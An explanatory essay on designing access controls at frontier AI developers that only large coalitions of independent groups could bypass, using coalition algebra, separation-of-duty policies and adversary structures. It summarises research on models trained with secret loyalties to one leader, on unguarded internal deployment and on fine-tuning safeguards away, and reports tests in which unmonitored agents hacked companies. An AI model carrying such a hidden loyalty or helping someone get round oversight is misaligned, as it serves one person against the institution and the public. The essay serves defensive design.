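# Designing access controls that only a large coalition from independent groups can bypass

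## Why two approvals may not stop the person at the top

Access control means deciding who may use a system and what each person may do with it. Each permission lets someone do a particular thing, such as read a file, change a program or move money. Most organisations assign permissions to guard against intruders and dishonest employees. Guarding against the person who runs the organisation is harder, because that person usually chooses who holds the permissions. Frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, have this problem. Their chief executives have authority over every engineer who guards the models, and some researchers think that a leader who got round those engineers could use the models to take power over a country.

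### One employee requests, another releases

A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer might let one employee request payments and require a different employee to release them. If one clerk could do both, that clerk could pay a friend's shell company without anyone else having to look. Security specialists call this arrangement separation of duty, which means dividing the permissions for a task so that no one person, or no group below a set size, can complete it. The two-person rule is the version for a single step, which goes ahead only if two authorised people consent. Each of them holds an approval right, the power to give one of the required consents.

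*Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, has managers consider separating authority, custody and accounting. In the payment example, one person would approve the transfer, another would control the bank account and a third would keep the books. GAO says this separation reduces the risk of management override, in which a manager bypasses the controls, but "cannot absolutely prevent it because of the risk of collusion", in which two or more employees act together.

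The two-approval rule works well against a lone thief. A clerk who wants to steal has to find an accomplice, and the colleague they approach may report them. The rule also works well against a stolen account, because a hacker with one employee's password can request a payment but not release it. Both cases are easy because the second employee loses nothing by refusing.

Now suppose the finance director wants to steal the money. The director manages both employees and can promote or dismiss them. The director tells the first to request a payment and the second to release it, perhaps with a story about a confidential deal, and neither need know that it is theft. If one refuses, the director can transfer that person and appoint someone more compliant. The paperwork is in order and carries two names, but only one person made the decision. GAO treats override and collusion as separate problems,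 but a boss who directs both approvers can get the same result as collusion without recruiting conspirators.

According to *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, partly because managers can often "override controls designed to prevent similar frauds by other employees". The board assigns the job of watching for override to "those charged with governance", usually a company's directors, whom the managers do not command.

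Fraud statistics partly fit this picture. *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a study of workplace fraud by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports a median loss of $55,000 for frauds by a single perpetrator and $324,000 for frauds by three or more. The median loss caused by owners and executives was more than nine times that caused by ordinary employees. A summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts the figure for owners and executives at about $475,000. More than half of the frauds happened because the organisation lacked controls or because somebody overrode them. These gaps do not measure override alone, since executives have access to larger sums and big schemes may need more people, but a company whose controls stop clerks and not directors is still exposed to the more expensive frauds.

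### What an AI developer has to protect

The most obvious asset is a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, given suitable hardware. Versions of the model without safeguards are another asset. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them, but inside the company the same model can run with these safeguards off. The training process also needs guarding, because anyone who changes the data or the code changes the resulting model. Compute, the stock of chips on which models train and run, needs guarding because it determines how much work a model can do for whoever directs it. Copying weights, running a model without its safeguards, tampering with a training run and claiming a large block of compute are all protected actions, meaning that the controls exist to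 restrict them.

News reports from autumn 2026 suggest that access inside these companies has been looser than outsiders might assume. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anybody with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size may once have deterred snoopers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain critical details such as model weights. One source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

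In October federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a listening device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer had entered no plea when ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) appeared, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers quickly concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employee access. That conclusion is fair for ordinary insiders, and a two-person rule is a good part of the answer to the threat they pose.

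Companies have run models without safeguards on purpose. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told a briefing that developers had not put safeguards in place on models they were running internally. Both companies in the article have acknowledged cases. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic said that its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Nobody has suggested that an executive was grabbing power in these tests. But someone at each company could evidently have a powerful model run with its protections off, and it matters how many other people had to agree.

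### Why the chief executive counts as a threat

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues call this kind of use "internal deployment" in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), meaning that an AI system is available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and perhaps only this way, and they warn that a company could accumulate power as a result without outsiders detecting it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this concern to individuals.

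Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always taken many people. A general needs soldiers and a president needs officials, any of whom may refuse to help or reveal the plan. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would remove the need to persuade them. The authors mean systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They considered such systems far beyond anything that existed in April 2025.

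Two of their routes involve the AI developer. A model has a secret loyalty if it is built to serve one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. They thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025 because it took so much technical work. Automated AI research would change that. A chief executive with sole command of the AI systems doing the research could have them insert the loyalty without telling any employee. The resulting models would help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies were relying on models that secretly served someone else. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI tools were weaker or because the company had given them too little access to the model's internals and training data.

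A leader can gain exclusive access to powerful models without secretly training them to be loyal. As models grow more dangerous, a company will let fewer people use the strongest ones, and most people would call that good security. The restriction may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and direct extra compute to favoured projects. Forethought thinks employees would find this hard to prevent even if they wanted to. Exclusive access also makes it easier to train a secret loyalty into a model, since a leader with better research models than everyone else can insert one that nobody else can find.

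For this reason they want security that is "robust to even the most senior insiders". Their suggestions include requiring several people's permission before anyone uses a model without safeguards, or allowing access only through an interface that logs every use. They would divide development among different human teams, even after AI can do the work, and have several people review all the code. Projects that use a great deal of compute could need more sign-offs. A developer could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several safe places, so that a later comparison would show whether the weights had changed. They admit that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can remove its safeguards, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time for research. Strict rules on access to the official unguarded version therefore do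 little if a researcher can make another one this way.

Estimates of how likely this is are guesses. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He also noted that an AI's loyalty to a company leader would have to stay secret for years, and that somebody with a new testing method and a stored copy of the weights could expose it long afterwards. The case for guarding against executives doesn't depend on a high probability, just as auditors plan for managers overriding controls without first showing that most managers are dishonest.

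### Could the leader simply remove the safeguards?

A chief executive who can dismiss the approvers can presumably also abolish the approval requirement. Researchers at Forethought concede that this is a real risk, but give several reasons to think safeguards would still help.

The paper argues that safeguards are harder for a leader to remove when there are more of them and when people have argued well for them. They are harder still to remove when they hardly slow research, because the leader then can't cite productivity as a reason. The leader has no authority to remove some measures, such as government oversight, and ending transparency or shared decision-making would disadvantage other powerful people, who can fight back. The paper also suggests that many of those who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would act if they already had the means but would not spend years acquiring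 them. Denying them an easy opportunity might prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could still succeed.

These replies differ in how much they depend on somebody noticing. Resistance depends on it entirely, because directors cannot object to a change they never hear about, and a government customer cannot enforce a contract term if it cannot see the breach. The difficulty of removing a control depends on it in large part. Dismantling the control takes some engineering work whether or not anyone is looking, but the leader faces the embarrassment of justifying it only if someone asks. The point about opportunists depends on it least, because a leader who would have to dismantle several controls before doing anything else may never begin. Fear of discovery helps deter opportunists too. Davidson told Filan that for much of the period in which AI is improving itself, a company considering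 a secret loyalty might conclude that it would probably get caught.

This safeguard is weak partly because people may not notice a leader undermining it. A leader can replace one approver or widen one exemption instead of openly ending the rule, and the automation that makes secret loyalties feasible also reduces the number of staff who might see something. Forethought proposes sharing information with many employees, government bodies and independent auditors, and protecting whistleblowers. Davidson goes further in the interview, urging employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out and to seek confirmation that nobody could insert a secret loyalty. These measures all help, but they help least where everyone who would notice reports to the leader.

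### Which groups could do it, and who commands them

Reviewers can judge a set of controls better by identifying which groups of people could together carry out the protected action, by any path, than by counting the signatures on a form. Each such group is a coalition. The most important are minimal coalitions, which need every member to carry out the action. Reviewers can then check how small these are and whether one person commands everyone in them.

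A safeguard that appears on the organisation chart to depend on two independent teams may in practice depend on only one. Davidson described to Filan an "ideal coalition" for inserting a secret loyalty into a model, made up of the team that shapes the model's values late in training and the team that tests for hidden aims. If the first team can read the second team's code, it can train the model to pass the tests and no longer needs the second team's help, even though the approval rules have not changed. Davidson's remedy is to keep the testing code where the first team cannot access it.

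A plan that needs more people is harder to carry out because any of them might refuse or report it. Davidson remarked that if a company told all its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the plan would backfire, since employees belong to a wider society. As an illustration, suppose each person a leader needs has a one-in-five chance of refusing or reporting, independently of the others. A plan that needs two people then succeeds with probability 0.8², or 64%, and one that needs eight succeeds with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. But if all eight work for the leader and the same threat of dismissal determines what each of them does, they all refuse or all comply, and the plan succeeds 80% of the time. Eight approvers under one boss would then be a weaker barrier than two who decide independently.

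## Listing every small group that could defeat the controls

To find which groups could defeat a company's controls, a reviewer has to learn what each protected action requires and who holds the permissions for it. The reviewer can then deduce the groups, on paper for a small team or with a computer for a large company. The result is a list of minimal coalitions, which are groups that could defeat the controls but would fail without any one of their members.

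### From permissions to coalitions

The reviewer starts by naming one protected action precisely enough that people would agree on whether it had happened. "Misusing the model" is too vague, but "running our strongest model on our own chips without its safeguards" is specific enough. Suppose this action requires three permissions: to launch a job on the company's chips, to release the weights to that job, and to switch off the safeguards. A and B can launch a job, C and D can release weights, and E and G can switch off safeguards.

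Either A or B will do for the launch, so the reviewer writes "or" between them. The action needs all three permissions, so the reviewer writes "and" between the brackets:

(A or B) and (C or D) and (E or G)

Expanding the formula means picking one person from each bracket in every possible way. Two people in each of three brackets give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal coalitions: {A,C,E}, {A,C,G}, {A,D,E}, {A,D,G}, {B,C,E}, {B,C,G}, {B,D,E} and {B,D,G}. {A,B,C,E} could also run the model, but it isn't minimal because {A,C,E} can do so without B.

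The hard part in practice is finding everyone who belongs in each bracket. Somebody who can reset C's password can release weights as C, and somebody who can instruct software can use whatever permissions it has. Software matters more as companies give work to AI agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats agents as permission holders and assumes that they may cooperate outside planned workflows. Under its approach, a dangerous combination of rights justifies a review even if no existing workflow joins them. If B can instruct an agent that can release weights, B belongs in the bracket with C and D, and B and E can then run the model without anyone else's help.

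The reviewer then repeats the exercise for every other path to the same result. Someone who wants the unguarded model might avoid the safeguard switch by loading the weights into their own software, restoring an old backup, or fine-tuning the safeguards away, as researchers at Forethought warned. The reviewer writes a formula for each path, joins the formulas with "or", and expands them into a list of groups. The reviewer then deletes any group that contains a smaller group on the list.

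*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) formalizes this procedure. It lists the set of parties that each feasible way of carrying out an action requires, then keeps only the sets that contain no smaller set from the list. These are exactly the minimal coalitions, because any group able to act must include everyone that at least one feasible way requires. The guarantee depends on a complete inventory of feasible ways. If the inventory omits a backup server, for example, the list will miss the coalitions that could act through it, and the controls will look stronger than they are.

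### An emergency account and an administrator

Now suppose the company worries about an outage at three in the morning and gives H emergency rights over both weights and safeguards. This is break-glass access, meaning emergency access that skips the normal approvals and that somebody reviews afterwards. H joins two of the brackets:

(A or B) and (C or D or H) and (E or G or H)

There are now 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways to fill the three places. In two of them H fills two places, which gives the pairs {A,H} and {B,H}. In another eight H fills one place, as in {A,H,E}, but none of these groups is minimal because H and either A or B can defeat the controls without the third person. The original eight groups of three are still minimal, so there are ten minimal coalitions, the smallest of which has two members. A reviewer who read only the ordinary procedure would still report a minimum of three, because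 the procedure requires three people.

Reading "and" this way assumes that one person may give two of the consents. "A manager and a clerk" can mean one person who is both or two different people, and the algebra that Li and Wang propose for such rules in *Beyond Separation of Duty* has a separate symbol for each meaning. If the company required a different person for each step, H could supply only one consent per job. {A,H} would no longer suffice, and the eight groups like {A,H,E} would go back on the list, which would then have sixteen minimal coalitions, all of three people. The controls would be stronger even though the list was longer, so the size of the smallest coalition is a better measure of weakness than the number of coalitions.

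J administers the access system and can edit everyone's rights. J holds none of the three permissions but could self-grant all three in a few minutes, so {J} is a coalition. The other ten coalitions stay on the list because none of them contains J, but the smallest coalition is now one person.

The controls are only as strong as the smallest group that can defeat them. If the company added two more reviewers to the ordinary procedure, the eight groups of three would become groups of five, but J could still act alone because J's route does not pass through the review. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which measures who has authority in systems built from AI agents, states that to raise the number of participants an outcome requires, a designer must remove every route open to a smallest coalition or make that route require more participants. The company might require a second administrator, K, to approve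 every change of rights, including any change to the rule that requires K. The smallest coalitions would then be {J,K}, {A,H} and {B,H}, and raising the minimum to three would mean removing or enlarging all of these pairs.

### Who could stop it

A blocking set is a group whose joint refusal makes the protected action impossible. With the original six people, A and B can block together because nobody else can launch a job. C and D can also block together, and so can E and G. A and C cannot, because B, D and E could go ahead without them.

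The blocking sets follow from the coalitions. A group that blocks the action must include at least one member of every minimal coalition, since otherwise some coalition would have all its members willing and could proceed. To complete the action somebody needs one person from every bracket, and to stop it somebody needs everyone in a single bracket. So the reviewer can get the blocking sets by swapping "and" and "or" in the formula:

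(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and G)

This is why people call the two lists mirror images. The swap also works backwards, since picking one person from each of the three blocking sets gives the eight coalitions again. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020) proves the same relation for networks of computers that have to agree on a shared record, where the minimal blocking sets follow from the minimal quorums alone. A reviewer with a complete list of minimal coalitions can therefore work out who could stop the action from that list alone.

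| People with rights | Minimal coalitions | Size of smallest | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, G | 8 | 3 | {A,B}, {C,D}, {E,G} |
| The same, plus H | 10 | 2 | {A,B}, {C,D,H}, {E,G,H} |
| The same, plus H and J | 11 | 1 | {A,B,J}, {C,D,H,J}, {E,G,H,J} |

Every blocking set in the last row includes J, because J can act alone and no refusal by other people would prevent that. J's own refusal would not stop A, C and E. J could strip them of their rights, but that would be an action rather than a refusal.

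*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for loss of civilian control, calls the size of the smallest blocking set the "interdiction number". If it is one, the model has a "pivot", a single member whose removal would block every violation. If only A could launch jobs and there were no other path to a violation, A would be a pivot. An honest A who resisted pressure could then prevent every violation, but work would also stop whenever A was ill.

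On a single path, the smallest blocking set is everyone who holds the permission with the fewest holders, so anybody can find it by counting. Li, Tripunitara and Wang, in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, use the same count to calculate how many absences a system can tolerate. The smallest coalition is much harder to find because it depends on how permissions overlap, and people collect odd combinations of permissions over the years.

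### Stating a minimum

A company that wants every unguarded run to require three people can write that as a rule and check the system against it. The standard form comes from *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (early version 2004). They write the policy as ssod(P,k), short for static separation of duty, where P is the set of permissions a task needs and k is a number of people. A system satisfies the policy if no group of fewer than k users together holds all the permissions in P. On a single path, this means the smallest coalition has at least k members.

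Li and colleagues require k to be more than one and no more than the number of permissions in P. If every permission has a holder, one holder per permission is always enough, so an action with three permissions can never need four people. A company that wants to require eight people has to divide the action into at least eight permissions. A system in which nobody has any permission satisfies every ssod policy, but nobody can do any work in it. Li and colleagues therefore pair these policies with resiliency policies, which require that enough people can still do the task when some are away.

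More people may hold permissions for an action than are needed to carry it out. In *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) represent ssod(P,k) as a requirement that at least k people hold some permission in P. This is equivalent to requiring at least k people to carry out the action if each permission has exactly one holder, as in a workflow that assigns one person to each step. The two requirements can differ when permissions have several holders. In the example with H, seven people hold some permission in P, but two are enough to carry out the action.

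The original six people satisfy ssod(P,3). With H, the system satisfies only ssod(P,2). Adding J doesn't change the result, because J holds no permission in P. The check would report a minimum of two people even though one is enough.

The error arises because a "static" policy describes permissions at one moment, and permissions change. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give the example of Bob, who may order goods. Bob places an order, loses the right to order, and then gains the right to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, though he never held both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling any unfinished task when somebody loses a permission it involves, or keeping a history of who did what.

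J's power raises the broader question of what access people could gain by using every power they already have to change rights. Computer scientists call this the safety problem. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies it for Next Generation Access Control, a model published by the American National Standards Institute. The paper defines a system as safe if no sequence of permitted changes gives any user access that the user lacks today. Hardly any working company would meet this definition, since every new hire needs access to something. A reviewer would do better to ask who could begin a sequence of changes that ends with a coalition smaller than k being able to defeat the controls. In the example, J could, and so could anyone able to appoint J's replacement.

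### Rules about roles

Large companies usually attach permissions to roles, such as "accounts clerk", and assign people to those roles instead of giving out permissions one by one. The usual way to separate duties in such a system is mutual exclusion, where the company forbids anyone from holding both of two particular roles. People still make several mistakes found in work on mutual exclusion from the 1990s.

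Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* states the aim as a safety condition, written ssod(P,2) in later notation, that no single user has every privilege a sensitive task needs. It also shows that an exclusion rule can fail when other roles hold the same privileges. Suppose that people who launch jobs may not join the release role, whose members can decrypt weights and copy them to the chips. If a backup role can decrypt and a support role can copy, a launcher who joins both gets the privileges the rule was meant to withhold. Kuhn's remedy is complete exclusion, under which no other role may have any privilege that belongs to a mutually exclusive role. He proved that this guarantees the safety condition if the system applies the exclusion rule when it assigns people to roles.

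Kuhn also proved that if any two roles exclude each other, no role can include all the others, which rules out the all-powerful "root" role found on many computers. This doesn't protect against J, whose role need not include the other roles because J can assign them. J could even obey the exclusion rule by creating three new accounts and giving each one a different role.

Some systems let a person hold two conflicting roles as long as the person doesn't use both in the same session. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out that this hardly separates duties, since a user can do half the task in one role, log out, then log in under the other role and finish it. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, thought a permanent ban on holding both roles was too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reason to act in both. They favoured rules based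 on history, which let a person use both roles but never perform every step on the same item. Under such a rule, somebody could order one batch of goods and approve payment for another.

An exclusion rule limits what one person may hold, while a static separation-of-duty (ssod) policy limits what a group may hold, and a system can easily satisfy one without the other. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give the example of a purchase that requires four permissions, which are to order the goods, record the invoice, confirm delivery and authorise payment. Company policy requires at least three people for each purchase and forbids anyone from being able to both order and pay. Suppose Alice can confirm delivery and authorise payment, and Bob can order goods and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, but together they hold all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase that should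 take three. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri prevent this by barring anyone from holding more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles, and by barring finance staff from the two roles that can order goods.

### Why the check is hard in theory

A computer can quickly check whether a company obeys its exclusion rules, because it only has to look at one person at a time. Checking whether a system satisfies ssod(P,k) is harder. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri proved that this problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer can quickly confirm a "no" given the right evidence, but no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The evidence for a "no" is a group of k − 1 people who together hold every permission in P. Adding up a group's permissions is quick, but finding the right group may mean searching through a very large number of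 them.

The proof uses a classic puzzle called set cover. Given a list of items and a collection of sets that each contain some of them, the task is to decide whether B of the sets together contain every item. The proof treats each item as a permission and each set as a user who holds the permissions in it. B sets then cover the list exactly when B users together hold every permission, which violates ssod(P,B+1). A method that quickly checked every access system would therefore quickly solve every set-cover puzzle, and nobody has found a way to do that.

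Shortcuts such as starting with the person who has the most access can miss the smallest group that could defeat the controls. Suppose that an action needs permissions 1 to 6. X holds 2, 3, 4 and 5, Y holds 1, 2 and 3, and Z holds 4, 5 and 6. Y and Z together hold all six, so two people can perform the action. A reviewer who started with X would add Y for permission 1 and Z for permission 6, and would report that the action takes three people.

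A company could instead check once whether its exclusion rules guarantee ssod(P,k) however it assigns people to roles. This problem is also coNP-complete, even when each rule covers only two roles and the company only wants to stop any one person from holding every permission in P. The paper calls this result "quite surprising", since people had relied on such rules for years. The work does depend on the number of roles rather than the number of users, which helps when there are far fewer roles, as at a European bank the paper cites with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

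The safety problem is also coNP-complete under what Tan and colleagues call mild assumptions. The number of cases their algorithm has to examine grows at worst like 1.45ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for brute force, where n is the number of possible links in the system. For n = 30, that is about 69,000 cases instead of about a billion. They found that groups of mutually exclusive attributes, which companies use to separate duties, push the algorithm close to its worst case.

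### Why real cases are usually manageable

These results describe the worst case, and a company's real problem may be much easier. If k is small, a computer can try every group. For a company of 3,000 people, checking ssod(P,2) means looking at 3,000 individuals, and checking ssod(P,3) means looking at about 4.5 million pairs. Checking ssod(P,5) this way is no longer practical, because there are about 3.4 trillion groups of four.

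It then helps to group people by which permissions in P they hold. Two people with the same permissions in P are interchangeable, so no minimal coalition contains both. Three permissions allow at most seven useful kinds of person, and ten allow at most 1,023, however many people the company employs. *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* (Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant, 2016) builds on this idea to show that the time needed to find a team can grow exponentially with the number of permissions but only modestly with the number of users. This suits a big company, because one protected action seldom needs more than a handful of permissions.

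Sorting people into kinds also keeps the list readable. The example with H has four kinds: launchers, releasers, those who control the safeguards, and H. Its ten coalitions fit on two lines, "one of each of the first three kinds" and "a launcher plus H". If an action needed ten permissions and each had its own five holders, the full list would have 5¹⁰ coalitions, or nearly ten million, while the sorted list would have one line.

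For larger cases, reviewers can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a large and/or formula true. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri show how to translate the check on exclusion rules into such a formula. Safety engineers use a similar tool, the fault tree, which uses "and" and "or" to show how small failures combine into a large one, such as the failure of a fire-protection system. The smallest combinations sufficient to cause the large failure are called minimal cut sets, and they are minimal coalitions with broken parts in place of people. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Barrère and Hankin (2020) used a solver related to SAT solvers to find the most probable minimal cut set and reported that the method was effective and efficient.

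Li, Tripunitara and Wang ran experiments on a related problem that is harder than ssod. They asked whether, after any s people go missing, the rest could still form d separate teams that each hold every permission. They generated random cases with up to 100 users and 10 permissions and ran them on a Pentium 4 computer with one gigabyte of memory. With three people absent and four to six teams required, typical runs took about half a second to two seconds. The program scaled well with more users as long as d was small, but it stopped scaling once d passed about eight, because each question then took the solver too long.

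Most of the speed came from skipping cases. If Alice holds every permission that Bob holds, a system that can survive without her can also survive without him. For 100 users and four absences, this cut the number of cases from about 3.9 million to 640.

The timings are encouraging, but they come from random data and don't measure the ssod check itself. An ssod check asks about one small team rather than several separate ones, so it avoids the parameter that the program couldn't handle. The number of permissions matters more. Crampton, Gutin and colleagues (2016) later proved in *Parameterized Resiliency Problems* that the full resiliency problem also becomes tractable in theory when there are few permissions, though they warn that the general technique behind the proof is unlikely to be efficient in practice. For a frontier developer, computing time is probably a smaller worry than an incomplete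 record of who can do what, which would undermine the result whatever solver is used.

### Willingness, loyalty and deception

Being on the list is not a sign of guilt. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a coalition that can break a control as "a structural witness to what it can do, not evidence of collusion". A, C and E may never have met, and the chance that all three would agree to take part may be tiny. Barrère and Hankin's method could in principle rank coalitions by probability, but it would need an estimate of each person's willingness, and nobody has reliable estimates.

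The list also assumes that every coalition will get the chance to act. Simon and Zurko recall a suggestion by the security researchers Clark and Wilson that the system should choose at random who performs each step, so that conspirators succeed only by luck. If the system picked one of the two eligible people for each step in the original example, A, C and E would all be chosen one time in eight. They could keep submitting the job until they were, unless somebody noticed the failed attempts.

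The list also doesn't show who is loyal to whom. The entry {A,C,E} is the same whether its members work for three rival departments or form a single dependence group, meaning people whom the same person or pressure can influence together, such as three employees of one director.

A single plotter can assemble a large coalition by deceiving its members. Simon and Zurko credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with a remark from 1973 that with two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient". That assumes the keyholders don't believe the same lie. Someone could get consent from three people who aren't conspirators by telling A that the job is a routine evaluation, C that the evaluation team needs the weights, and E that a safety test requires the safeguards off. A reviewer can allow for this by noting beside each permission what its holder sees before agreeing.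 If A sees only a job number and a request for chips, anyone with a plausible story could easily get A's consent.

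## Measuring whether approvers are independent of one leader

A list of minimal coalitions shows how many people a plot needs, but not how many leaders would have to back it. To find the number of leaders, the reviewer has to identify who can pressure each person, then count the sources of pressure instead of the people.

### Grouping approvers by who can move them

In the original six-person example, A or B launches the job, C or D releases the weights, and E or G switches off the safeguards. Suppose that A, B and C work for the head of infrastructure, D works for the head of security, and E and G work for the head of safety. Each head can dismiss their own staff, so each team is a dependence group. The set {A,D,E} includes people from all three teams, but {A,C,E} includes people from only two, because A and C have the same boss. The heads of infrastructure and safety could therefore work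 together to get the model running without anyone in security.

The group count is the smallest number of dependence groups represented in any minimal coalition. Here it is two, although the smallest coalition has three people. To find it, the reviewer labels each person with their group, counts the different groups in each minimal coalition, and takes the lowest count.

A reorganisation can lower the group count without changing anyone's permissions. If G moves to the infrastructure team, {A,C,G} falls within one team and the count drops to one. A review of permissions alone would miss this, so the company has to redo the count whenever reporting lines change.

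The power to dismiss is the easiest kind of leverage to look up, but a reviewer should also ask who sets each approver's pay, who decides promotions, and who else could reward or harm the approver, for instance by withdrawing sponsorship of a work visa. These may be different people. If the head of infrastructure also chairs the committee that sets E's bonus, that one person has leverage over A, C and E, and the count is one even though E has a different boss. When groups overlap like this, the reviewer looks for the fewest leaders who together have leverage over every member of some minimal coalition.

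If a company lets AI agents give some of the approvals, copies of the same model should count as one dependence group, because whoever trains or instructs that model can influence all their decisions at once.

### Why the count falls to one at the top

All three heads report to the chief executive, who can dismiss them and everyone below them. When the reviewer puts everyone the chief executive can remove into one group, all six approvers are in it, so the count is one. Adding twenty approvers in ten new departments would leave the count at one if the chief executive could remove them too.

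A reviewer who reports a group count should state whose power it measures, because the same company can have more than one correct count. If two department heads would have to conspire to bypass the controls, but the chief executive could do so without any other leader's cooperation, the count is two for department heads and one for the chief executive. A board majority that can replace the chief executive may also have power over every approver.

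The count rises above one at the chief executive's level only if every minimal coalition includes somebody whom the chief executive cannot sway, which means that the people the chief executive cannot sway must include a blocking set. Whether they do depends on which approvers are independent as well as how many. Suppose the company spreads independence evenly by making A, C and E fully independent, which is half of its approvers. The chief executive can still use B, D and G, so the count remains one. If the company instead makes only E and G independent, perhaps by giving both places to another organisation's employees, nobody can switch off the safeguards without at least one of them.

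The group count is deliberately pessimistic. It treats the power to dismiss people as full control over them, although people do refuse their bosses, sometimes at great personal sacrifice. A leader who can also choose successors may replace those who refuse, and a count that depended on approvers' courage would be hard to check.

### How cryptographers list who may be corrupted together

Cryptographers met the same difficulty in multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private data to one another. Early methods were guaranteed to work as long as no more than t parties cheated. This treats every group of t parties as equally likely to cheat together, which makes little sense if three of the parties share an owner.

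In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the threshold t, the maximum number of parties an adversary can corrupt, with an adversary structure, which lists every set of parties that one adversary might corrupt together. They developed the idea in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000). In *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q² adversary structures*, Smith and Stiglic add the formal requirement that if a set is on the list, all its subsets are too, since anyone who can corrupt three parties can corrupt two of them. A threshold is the special case in which the list contains every set of up to t parties.

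*Secure message transmission in the presence of a fully generalised adversary* (2015) gives an example in which an adversary can control any one of three sets of the wires that carry a message: {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} or {1,5}. A designer who could specify only the maximum number of wires the adversary can control would have to choose three, and would then also defend against an attack on {3,4,5}, which the adversary cannot mount.

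*General adversaries in unconditional multi-party computation* says that Hirt and Maurer adapted their idea from secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret so that only certain combinations of people can recover it. The list of those combinations is called an access structure. A company's list of coalitions is an access structure for a protected action, and its list of the people each leader can sway is an adversary structure. The controls withstand every listed adversary if no set in the adversary structure contains a minimal coalition. If a chief executive can sway everybody, the whole workforce is one of those sets, and no quorum rule can pass this test.

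Hirt and Maurer considered a list of the sets of parties that might be corrupted together. They proved that if the corrupted parties only snoop, multiparty computation can be perfectly secure exactly when no two sets on the list cover all the parties. If the corrupted parties may also break the rules, the condition is that no three sets cover all the parties.

The two-set condition also matters for approvals. If two department heads between them command every approver, no quorum rule can prevent each head both from carrying out the protected action with their own staff alone and from blocking it by ordering those staff to refuse. For the action to go ahead when the first head's staff all refuse, the second head's staff must be able to approve it by themselves, which lets the second head act alone. With three dependence groups, the company can meet both aims by requiring approval from any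 two. With only two groups, it can require both to agree if it accepts that either can block the action.

Lists can get very long. In *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, Hirt and Tschudi expect an adversary structure for 25 parties to contain around a million sets, and their protocols require more work as that number grows. They still think lists describe real requirements better than thresholds when there are few parties, and are sometimes the only workable choice when the parties are of very different types. A company's approvers are usually few and of very different types. The company can also keep its list short by writing down only the largest set of approvers each leader can sway, since a leader who can sway that set can also sway any subset of it.

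### Why six approvers may be little safer than three

An adversary structure records whether one leader could corrupt certain people together, but not how likely they are to give in. To see how much shared pressure can matter, suppose each approver normally goes along with an improper request with probability 0.1. With probability 0.05, a shared pressure raises this to 0.8 for all of them. For example, the leader may have threatened to close the department, or everyone may believe that a rival is about to win. With or without this pressure, each approver decides separately.

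On average, an approver complies with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135. A reviewer who knew only this average and assumed independence would calculate that three approvers all comply with probability 0.135³, or about 0.0025. The correct figure is

0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.027

which is about eleven times as high. The pressured cases make up only a twentieth of the total, but they account for 96% of the occasions on which all three comply.

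Doubling the number of approvers to six only halves the risk, to about 0.013, whereas the reviewer who assumed independence would expect about 0.000006. Under the common pressure, the system would need fourteen approvers to reach the 0.0025 risk that the reviewer expected from three.

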